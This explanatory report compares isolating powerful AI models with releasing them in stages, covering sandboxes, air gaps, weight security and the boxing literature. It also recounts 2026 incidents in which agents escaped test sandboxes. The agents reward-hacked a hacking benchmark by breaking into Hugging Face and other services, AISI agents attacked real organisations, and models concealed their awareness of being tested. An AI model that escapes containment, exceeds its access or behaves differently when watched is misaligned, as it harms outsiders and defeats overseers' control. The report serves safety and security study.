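# Isolating Powerful AI Models or Releasing Them in Stages: The Arguments, the Record and the Lessons of Biosafety

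## What is the difference between containing a model and releasing it gradually?

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, software code, images or other material in response to a request. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the strongest models by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple calculations and adjusting the numbers in those calculations until the output is useful. These numbers are the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model.

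Many models now work as agents. An agent uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or access to a company's files, to carry out a multi-step task with limited supervision. The amount of supervision varies a good deal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scale that starts at level 0, for a system that only answers prompts. A system at level 2 carries out a multi-step plan and stops at checkpoints for human review. A system at level 4 can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment.

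A developer that fears harm from a powerful AI model can contain it or release it gradually. Containment, also called isolation, limits what the model can reach or affect while people train, test or use it. Graduated release, also called staged release, limits who can use the model. The developer opens it to successively larger groups of users and decides before each step whether to go ahead. The two are easy to confuse because people casually call both "holding a model back" and companies often do both at once.

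Models are usually contained in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep their actions from having any effect outside. The term is much older than generative AI. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes an environment where an untrusted program has only essential permissions and usually cannot access the file system or the network. An air gap is a more drastic measure that physically separates a computer system from the internet and all other networks. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people then have to carry data across by hand, on a device such as a USB drive. Egress control is milder and limits what data may leave a system, by which route and in what quantity.

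### The life of a model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public but published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) describes training on public internet data, private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by further training to make the model a well-behaved assistant. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training. It also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers used to find out what the model could do when it refused nothing.

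What a model can reach matters even during training, when hardly anyone can use it and the question of release has not yet arisen. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks with working tools, which can do damage.

Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first such review of any model, before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The kind of tasks Anthropic was worried about, long ones on a live network,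 were hard to test in advance.

Those behaviours came to light during internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it. This stage gets less attention than a public launch and probably deserves more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and let them read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer's copy can do. The stage typically lasts weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

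Limited access came next, in April, when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only defensive cybersecurity work. It restricted access because the company had seen in testing that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill is equally useful for breaking into software and for repairing it.

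Limited access of this kind is usually structured access, meaning that people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without having a copy of the model. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides the controls into two categories. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it. Under trusted access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose before granting access to a more capable or less restricted model.

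Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June 2026 it released a newer model of the same class in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and hand them to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. By November this arrangement had become routine. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can have Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

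Some developers go further and publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025. This is called releasing a model with open weights, and it cannot be undone. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time before restoring it. Toh and Jain observe that a developer loses all these options for each downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the copy are a poor substitute. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, which Meta had released with open weights, for under $200 of computing.

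### Two limits, four combinations

Containment matters from the first day of training. Graduated release starts to matter when someone outside the development team first gets access, and it effectively ends when the developer publishes the weights. Between those two points, the developer can adjust containment and access independently.

| | The model can reach little | The model can reach a great deal |
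|---|---|---|
| **Few people can use it** | A new model in a sandbox, open only to a testing team | An internal research agent that edits the company's code and launches training runs |
| **Many people can use it** | A public chatbot that answers in text and cannot run code on the developer's servers | A public agent that browses the web and works in its users' own files and accounts |

A model can be unreleased without being contained. An internal research agent may have access to more systems than any model on sale. Kwon and Casper note that an external chatbot cannot modify a company's production systems, while an internal AI research system might be able to. Outsiders most easily misjudge this case, because keeping the model unreleased looks cautious. The public chatbot is the opposite case, with perhaps millions of users but access to very little.

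In practice the two limits affect each other. Customers connect a model to their own systems and set many of its permissions, so a developer that admits more users usually ends up with a model that has access to more systems. During early testing of Fable 5, for example, the payments company Stripe had it rework a codebase of 50 million lines. Open weights do not fit in the table, because whoever downloads the model decides what to connect it to and whom to let in.

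Fable and Mythos users reach the same model but not the same abilities. A classifier that blocks requests about hacking restricts what a particular user can get out of the model without changing the model's connections. It is one of Shevlane's use controls, so it belongs with graduated release, which in its current form determines who can use which abilities.

### Three dangers

The risks fall into three groups: accidents, misuse and theft of the weights. This is similar to a common division in the literature. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), for example, lists misuse, misalignment and security as the risks of internal deployment. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not want.

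An accident is harm that nobody intended. The term covers both a coding agent deleting the wrong files and unauthorised acts by the model itself. The best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the central online repository for open models. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it happened "during evaluation of our models". In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called it the most severe activity of this kind that it had identified. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Limits on what such a model can reach protect against accidents if they hold, but a slower release schedule does not, because the model has no customers.

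Graduated release still helps indirectly with accidents. The first few hundred users will run into some of a model's odd failures, and the developer can fix those before a few million people use it. Testing alone will not find every failure, as the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview showed, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a developer's formal case for a model's safety cannot rule out unknown risks. But this benefit depends on the first failures being small.

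Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with the model. For this kind of harm, the strengths of the two strategies are nearly reversed. Somebody who wants malicious code needs only the text of an answer, and a sandbox that let no answers out would make the model useless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. To guard against misuse, a developer has to choose its users or restrict what unknown users can obtain. OpenAI, much like Anthropic, gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. The difficulty, according to *Beyond Release* (2025), is that wider access brings in both more legitimate users and more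 malicious ones, and affects the developer's ability to intervene.

Employees can also misuse a model, and they may have access to the helpful-only version. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people have each tier of internal access, which amounts to graduated release within the company.

Theft of the weights defeats both containment and gradual release. A thief with a copy can strip out the safeguards, connect the model to anything and share it with anyone, much as if the developer had published it. Neither a waiting list for customers nor a sandbox around an agent's workspace stops an intruder who gets into the servers where the weights are stored. The developer has to protect the weights themselves by tightly controlling what data leaves those servers and limiting access to a few staff. This extends containment from the running program to the file that holds the weights.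 Keeping a model unreleased may also help slightly, since Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

These dangers overlap. A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to an outside machine, which would be both an accident and a theft. A rival can also take much of a model's value without touching the weights, through distillation, by sending the model many requests and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this, and one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect them. Only controls on access help against distillation, because it relies on ordinary use of the model.

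### The comparison with biology

People who work on these limits often look to biology, because laboratories have for decades done legitimate research on organisms that could spread irreversibly and do great harm if they escaped. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, written in 2023, patterned its "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels, the four graded sets of laboratory precautions. Biologists distinguish biosafety, which protects people from accidental exposure to dangerous organisms, from biosecurity, which protects the organisms from theft and misuse. AI debates tend to run the two together. For AI, biosafety is the natural comparison for accidents, and biosecurity for misuse and stolen weights. Biologists have also long argued about dual-use research, which is done for legitimate ends but has results that could also cause serious harm. That argument is about who may learn what,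 so it is more relevant to releasing models than to isolating them.

It is not settled who should make such decisions for AI. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and states that its own Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Nine weeks later, the company judged its safeguards good enough to offer a model of the same class to everyone. Laws in California and New York require developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that these laws set no minimum standard for the plan. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, control the tiers of access instead of developers. Developers and governments both face the question of which limits suit which danger, how long those limits should last, and who should have the authority to lift them.

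## How is a model isolated, and what does isolation cost?

A developer that isolates a model must decide how strictly to do it. When a model acts as an agent, it writes commands, and a separate program, often called a harness, runs them on a computer and sends back the results. Developers mostly isolate the computer that runs the commands, because that is where a command can do damage. Only the strictest arrangements also isolate the machines that hold the model.

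### From a restricted process to a separate cluster

In the lightest form of isolation, the operating system runs the agent's commands as a restricted process, an ordinary program with few permissions. The process receives the task's files and tools, and returns text and finished files through a folder the developer has chosen. This is enough to stop an agent from accidentally deleting work elsewhere on the machine, and it uses almost no extra computing power, so a developer can run thousands of such processes side by side. But the process shares its operating system with every other program on the machine, so a single flaw in that system or a careless permission can expose the rest of the machine.

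A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running inside a real one. The developer copies in whatever the task needs, copies out the results and deletes the rest, so an agent that damages the virtual machine damages only a disposable copy. Virtual machines on the same computer still share the software that keeps them apart. That software is smaller than a full operating system and easier to check, but it can also have flaws. A virtual machine also doesn't restrict network access unless someone configures it to. With an ordinary internet connection, the agent inside can contact the same computers as any laptop.

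The developer can therefore route the machine's connections through a gateway that allows only approved addresses. An agent might then be able to download programming libraries and read documentation, but reach nothing else online. This keeps the agent away from other people's systems as long as the list of approved addresses is short, the sites on it are trustworthy and the gateway works. Somebody also has to maintain the list, and researchers under deadline will usually want to add to it.

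One-way transfer depends much less on software settings. A data diode is a hardware link, typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so data cannot flow back. If the diode points inward, software and data can reach the model but nothing can leave through the link, which suits a system that holds secrets. If it points outward, logs and results can come out but nobody outside can send in commands. Either way, it prevents the two-way exchange needed to control a machine remotely. A diode does not check what passes in the permitted direction, so a poisoned file or a harmful answer can still get through. The sender also gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact, and nobody can hold a conversation with a model through a single diode.

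The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which the cluster is physically separate and data enters or leaves only when people carry it. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes how this could work for testing, with the models running on dedicated machines. An air gap prevents intruders from reaching the cluster over the internet and agents inside it from getting online. The people, equipment and storage devices that enter or leave remain a risk.

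In practice, developers combine these measures. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, recommends overlapping layers of control so that security does not depend on any single one. Its later guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), covers tests in which an agent can run code or testers have switched off a model's safeguards. It advises testers to give agents only short-lived, quickly revocable credentials and to rehearse the emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards.

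### What still crosses an air gap

An air-gapped cluster is useless if nothing can ever enter or leave it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for an AI company whose whole research network is air-gapped, and a good part of the draft covers what must still cross the gap.

Software has to come in because programs need updates and researchers write new code. The draft allows only tested, digitally signed code on the machines that hold the weights. Training data also has to come in, and it is harder to admit safely because a text file can contain material designed to corrupt a model trained on it. New data would wait in a separate staging area until automated checks and a human reviewer had cleared it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks do not stop a sophisticated attacker and that reliable detection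 is an unsolved research problem.

An isolated model's results have to leave the protected areas, and the staff who come and go every day remember what they have seen. The draft sorts employees into five levels of vetting and monitoring. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its people well enough without help from a government.

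The air gap in this plan surrounds a network that may cover several sites, including a remote office in San Francisco. Encrypted links would join the sites, and two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect each link in case one device has a hidden weakness. The draft also lists as an open question whether such links can withstand attack by a determined state.

All this is expensive, and construction is the slowest part. The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray radio signals. AI chips would need security features that take years to develop and that current commercial chips only partly have. A company that waited until it needed this level of isolation could not add it quickly.

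### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty half a century ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program, would certainly solve this confinement problem, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". A program can hardly run without requesting something from the operating system, and even an innocent-looking request can carry information.

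Lampson sorted possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other records that someone else can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. His example was the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which an outsider can observe.

A carefully designed operating system can close most storage channels. For the others, Lampson proposed that the customer, rather than the program, should determine what goes into the channel. If the customer works out the bill from a published price list, the program cannot hide a message in it. To block covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate meaningless activity to drown out a signal. This can be inefficient, so for customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson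 suggested only limiting how much information the channel can carry. The same idea is now applied to protecting model weights.

He doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in an even moderately complex system. He promised only that a confined program would not leak, not that a program that worked when free would still work in confinement. He also required a confined program to keep no memory from one use to the next. A model with fixed weights meets that condition by itself, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks does not.

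The parallel with AI does not hold for the legitimate channel. Lampson's customer wanted the program's answer and had no reason to fear it, whereas a very capable AI's answer may be the dangerous part, and the person who reads it may be the weakest point in the system.

### Keeping an AI in a box

That worry appears throughout the early proposals for "boxing" an advanced AI. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. One reason was that an oracle might manipulate the people who questioned it, and physical isolation fails if the AI persuades someone to release it.

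In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treated containment more as an engineering problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. They defined containment as preventing the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping observations of the AI accurate while people test it. The second part gets less attention. They thought the measures others had proposed for a superintelligent AI were too burdensome for any project with competitors, and called for lighter ones that developers would adopt. They followed this paper with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

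Others doubted that the field was ready for engineering. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) describes boxing as control over what passes between an AI and people, and calls the available concepts too imprecise for practical use. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that powerful systems cannot be contained. He cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who observed that a perfectly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because people would gain nothing from building an AI that gave them no information.

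Yampolskiy also cites a mathematical argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no checker can always tell whether running a given program would harm people. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first and does something harmful only if the first finishes. If such a checker existed, its answer for the second program would show whether the first ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

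The proof is sound but has limited practical reach. It covers arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, and a checker could still be right about many particular ones. More importantly, a sandbox limits what any program inside it can reach, harmful or not, without having to predict what the program will do. The argument therefore counts mainly against plans to inspect an AI's proposals one by one and let out only those certain to be safe. Chalmers's point is harder to rebut, because every useful answer also gives the AI a way to affect the world outside the box.

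### Keeping thieves out

Protecting a model's weights is meant to keep people out, whereas a box is meant to contain the model. The standard reference on weight protection is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, defined five security levels. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, an AI security company run by co-author Dan Lahav, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

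Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart explained that a developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs, level 3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. Thiergart added that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, which is far below level 5.

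The SL5 draft is named after that highest level and describes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. A non-profit task force founded in March 2025 wrote the draft. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) argues that market forces will not achieve this alone, even though companies have good commercial reasons to guard their models. The threats it lists include bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, which few companies prepare for on their own.

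One of the draft's measures is Lampson's cheaper alternative on a large scale. A physical limit on outgoing data would surround the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief could not get the weights out quickly even if every other defence had failed. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and that the link can carry at most 1 gigabyte a day. The time needed to send out the weights is their size divided by the daily limit:

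2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 2,000 days

That is about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. However, a harmful message of 300 words takes up about 2 kilobytes, one part in 500,000 of the day's allowance, so it passes immediately.

The limit therefore protects strongly against the theft of weights, including an attempt by a model to copy itself elsewhere, but it does not prevent harmful answers. It also does little to protect a company's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

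A limit this tight is practical only for a model with few users. If a million customers each received a thousand words a day, the daily total would be about 6 gigabytes. With a limit that high, the weights could be sent out in 333 days. The SL5 draft is written mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, whose best models would earn more if used internally than if used to serve customers. Even these companies would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

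### Do realistic tests need the internet?

Another drawback of isolation is that a closed test may not show what a model can do in the open. People argued about this in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that an ordinary sandbox was no longer enough and that testers "need true air gap", because agents will look for weaknesses in whatever contains them. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that testers should "definitely" consider one. Their argument is strong, because a test of hacking ability puts a model skilled at hacking behind a software barrier, often with its safeguards switched off.

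Yang (杨), in *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Lahav, by contrast, argued that some models may need access to the real internet under controlled conditions. Lahav said testers have a duty to find out what a model can do, which requires tests as close as possible to the threat they are meant to represent. His company's own configuration error had helped to connect some models to the internet by accident, which made its position in the debate awkward. Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, was more cautious and said that models were already being tested on the internet, deliberately or not, and that the damage was done.

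By then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had discovered that testing agents with open internet access was risky. It had been giving them this access, with some safety filters off, to match the tools of a real attacker. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one hacking exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. In the meantime it tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's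 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The two sides are closer than they sound, because Lahav asked for controlled access and only for some models. Testers can also learn a good deal by building a copy of part of the internet inside an air gap, with imitation companies to attack. But a copy is always simpler than the original, and a model that fails against it might succeed outside. A closed test can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is, and a developer could then release it too widely. The risks of a test on the open internet fall on strangers who never agreed to take part. That seems reason enough to start with the closed test and to open a connection only for a question that the copy cannot answer, with a short list of approved addresses and someone watching. An air gap also prevents a common kind of mistake, because a machine with no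 connection cannot be put online by a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes supposedly offline tests that were put on the open internet in this way.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adopted the sensible standard that the environment for any such test must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

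### When the model suspects a test

Closed tests have a further problem, which concerns the second part of Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's definition, the accuracy of what testers observe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) also reported the figure, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

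A model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is or behave any differently, so the figure is easy to overinterpret. It also covers only the suspicions that testers could detect. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

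There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more frequent when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and less frequent when they strengthened it. A model that recognises a test may therefore seem safer than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could look harmless throughout its evaluation and act differently after release.

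Good behaviour in a closed test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but bad behaviour keeps most of its weight as evidence. A model might break a rule only because it believes that no real person will be harmed, and that belief can be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of AISI's July incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

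The July incident also weakens the case for open testing as a solution. The people were real and the internet connection was live, but Mythos 5 still took them for part of the exercise. Disguising tests better is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. These problems affect tests of ability less than tests of conduct because a model can hide its skills but cannot fake ones it lacks.

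Testers can partly compensate by examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the access this requires. Anthropic already examines its own models this way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the company's automated behavioural audits. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness, so outsiders cannot tell how much to discount the reassuring results.

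## How well did isolation hold in 2026?

Isolation failed repeatedly in 2026, at more than one developer. The reported harm was limited. But several times a model that its developer believed to be offline had reached the internet, and in the worst case nearly eight weeks passed before the company began a full investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the safeguards on its public products and relied on a sandbox without internet access. An internal research model was responsible for most of what followed, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller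 part.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents searched for the answers on the internet and eventually in Hugging Face's private systems. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as its developers intended. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

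According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service between 11 and 13 July, and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counts four other services that the agents hacked. At one, the cloud company Modal, the agents took over a customer's application, but Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

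OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

The dates are more troubling than the damage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access; an internal team sees instances of it at about this time | 0 |
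| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | A second alert; responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline | 40 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 42 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | 43 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who is behind it | 51 |
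| 19 July | A third alert leads to the full investigation | 54 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |

During the 54 days, people at OpenAI noticed signs of the agents' activity three times before 19 July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

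Counting from 8 July, when the agents gained the access that led to Hugging Face, gives a more favourable figure of 11 days. But Hugging Face still noticed the attack first. It had already gone to the police when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

### The pause and what it cost

OpenAI first shut down the test. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that it had encrypted the model and barred researchers from it.

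The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on other models, the latest it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

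In the meantime, OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research environment. It now required a stronger sandbox for any work that ran code written by a model. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough for an agent to reach the internet or another internal network. Many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environment.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Automated systems check a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, a suspicious test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it.

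Monitoring and investigation are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitors need roughly 20 hours of chip time for every 100 hours spent running the models they monitor, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays to OpenAI's research may well have cost more, but the company has not published a figure.

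The Hugging Face incident does not account for all of this cost. Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In early August the company had found that Astra, its next model, might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Its safety policy required stronger protections for a model with that ability, whether or not another model had misbehaved.

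### The September incident and offline training

A real failure soon tested the new arrangements. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

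OpenAI had become far better at noticing an escape, but stopping one still took much longer than the 30 minutes its new rules allowed for the most serious alerts. The delay came even though someone had seen the alert almost at once.

The company paused again, this time suspending training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. The pause presumably included the large training run it had restarted three weeks earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error and reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI decided to train a replacement for the research model from scratch rather than resume it.

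Since then OpenAI has trained its strongest models without internet access. A model that will browse the web for customers has to practise browsing, so OpenAI stored a large collection of web pages for the models to search and read offline (程, 2026, *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*). The company intends to keep the ban on internet access until it trusts its safeguards. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (凤凰网科技, 2026) quotes the company as saying that offline training is the responsible choice given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. This puts OpenAI closer to the people who wanted an air gap in the summer's dispute.

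OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxes as the main protection during research and close monitoring as the main one once staff begin to use a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training work now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a research model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt it. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide to give the order, which was the slow part in July.

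OpenAI has also proposed a more general rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It admits that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

### Failures at other developers

OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than any of its competitors, partly because it went back through its records after July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, Reuters reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered one batch in mid-September. In another case, an agent in June got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard of it only in September. OpenAI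 found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

Outside researchers discovered at least one episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their report, and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

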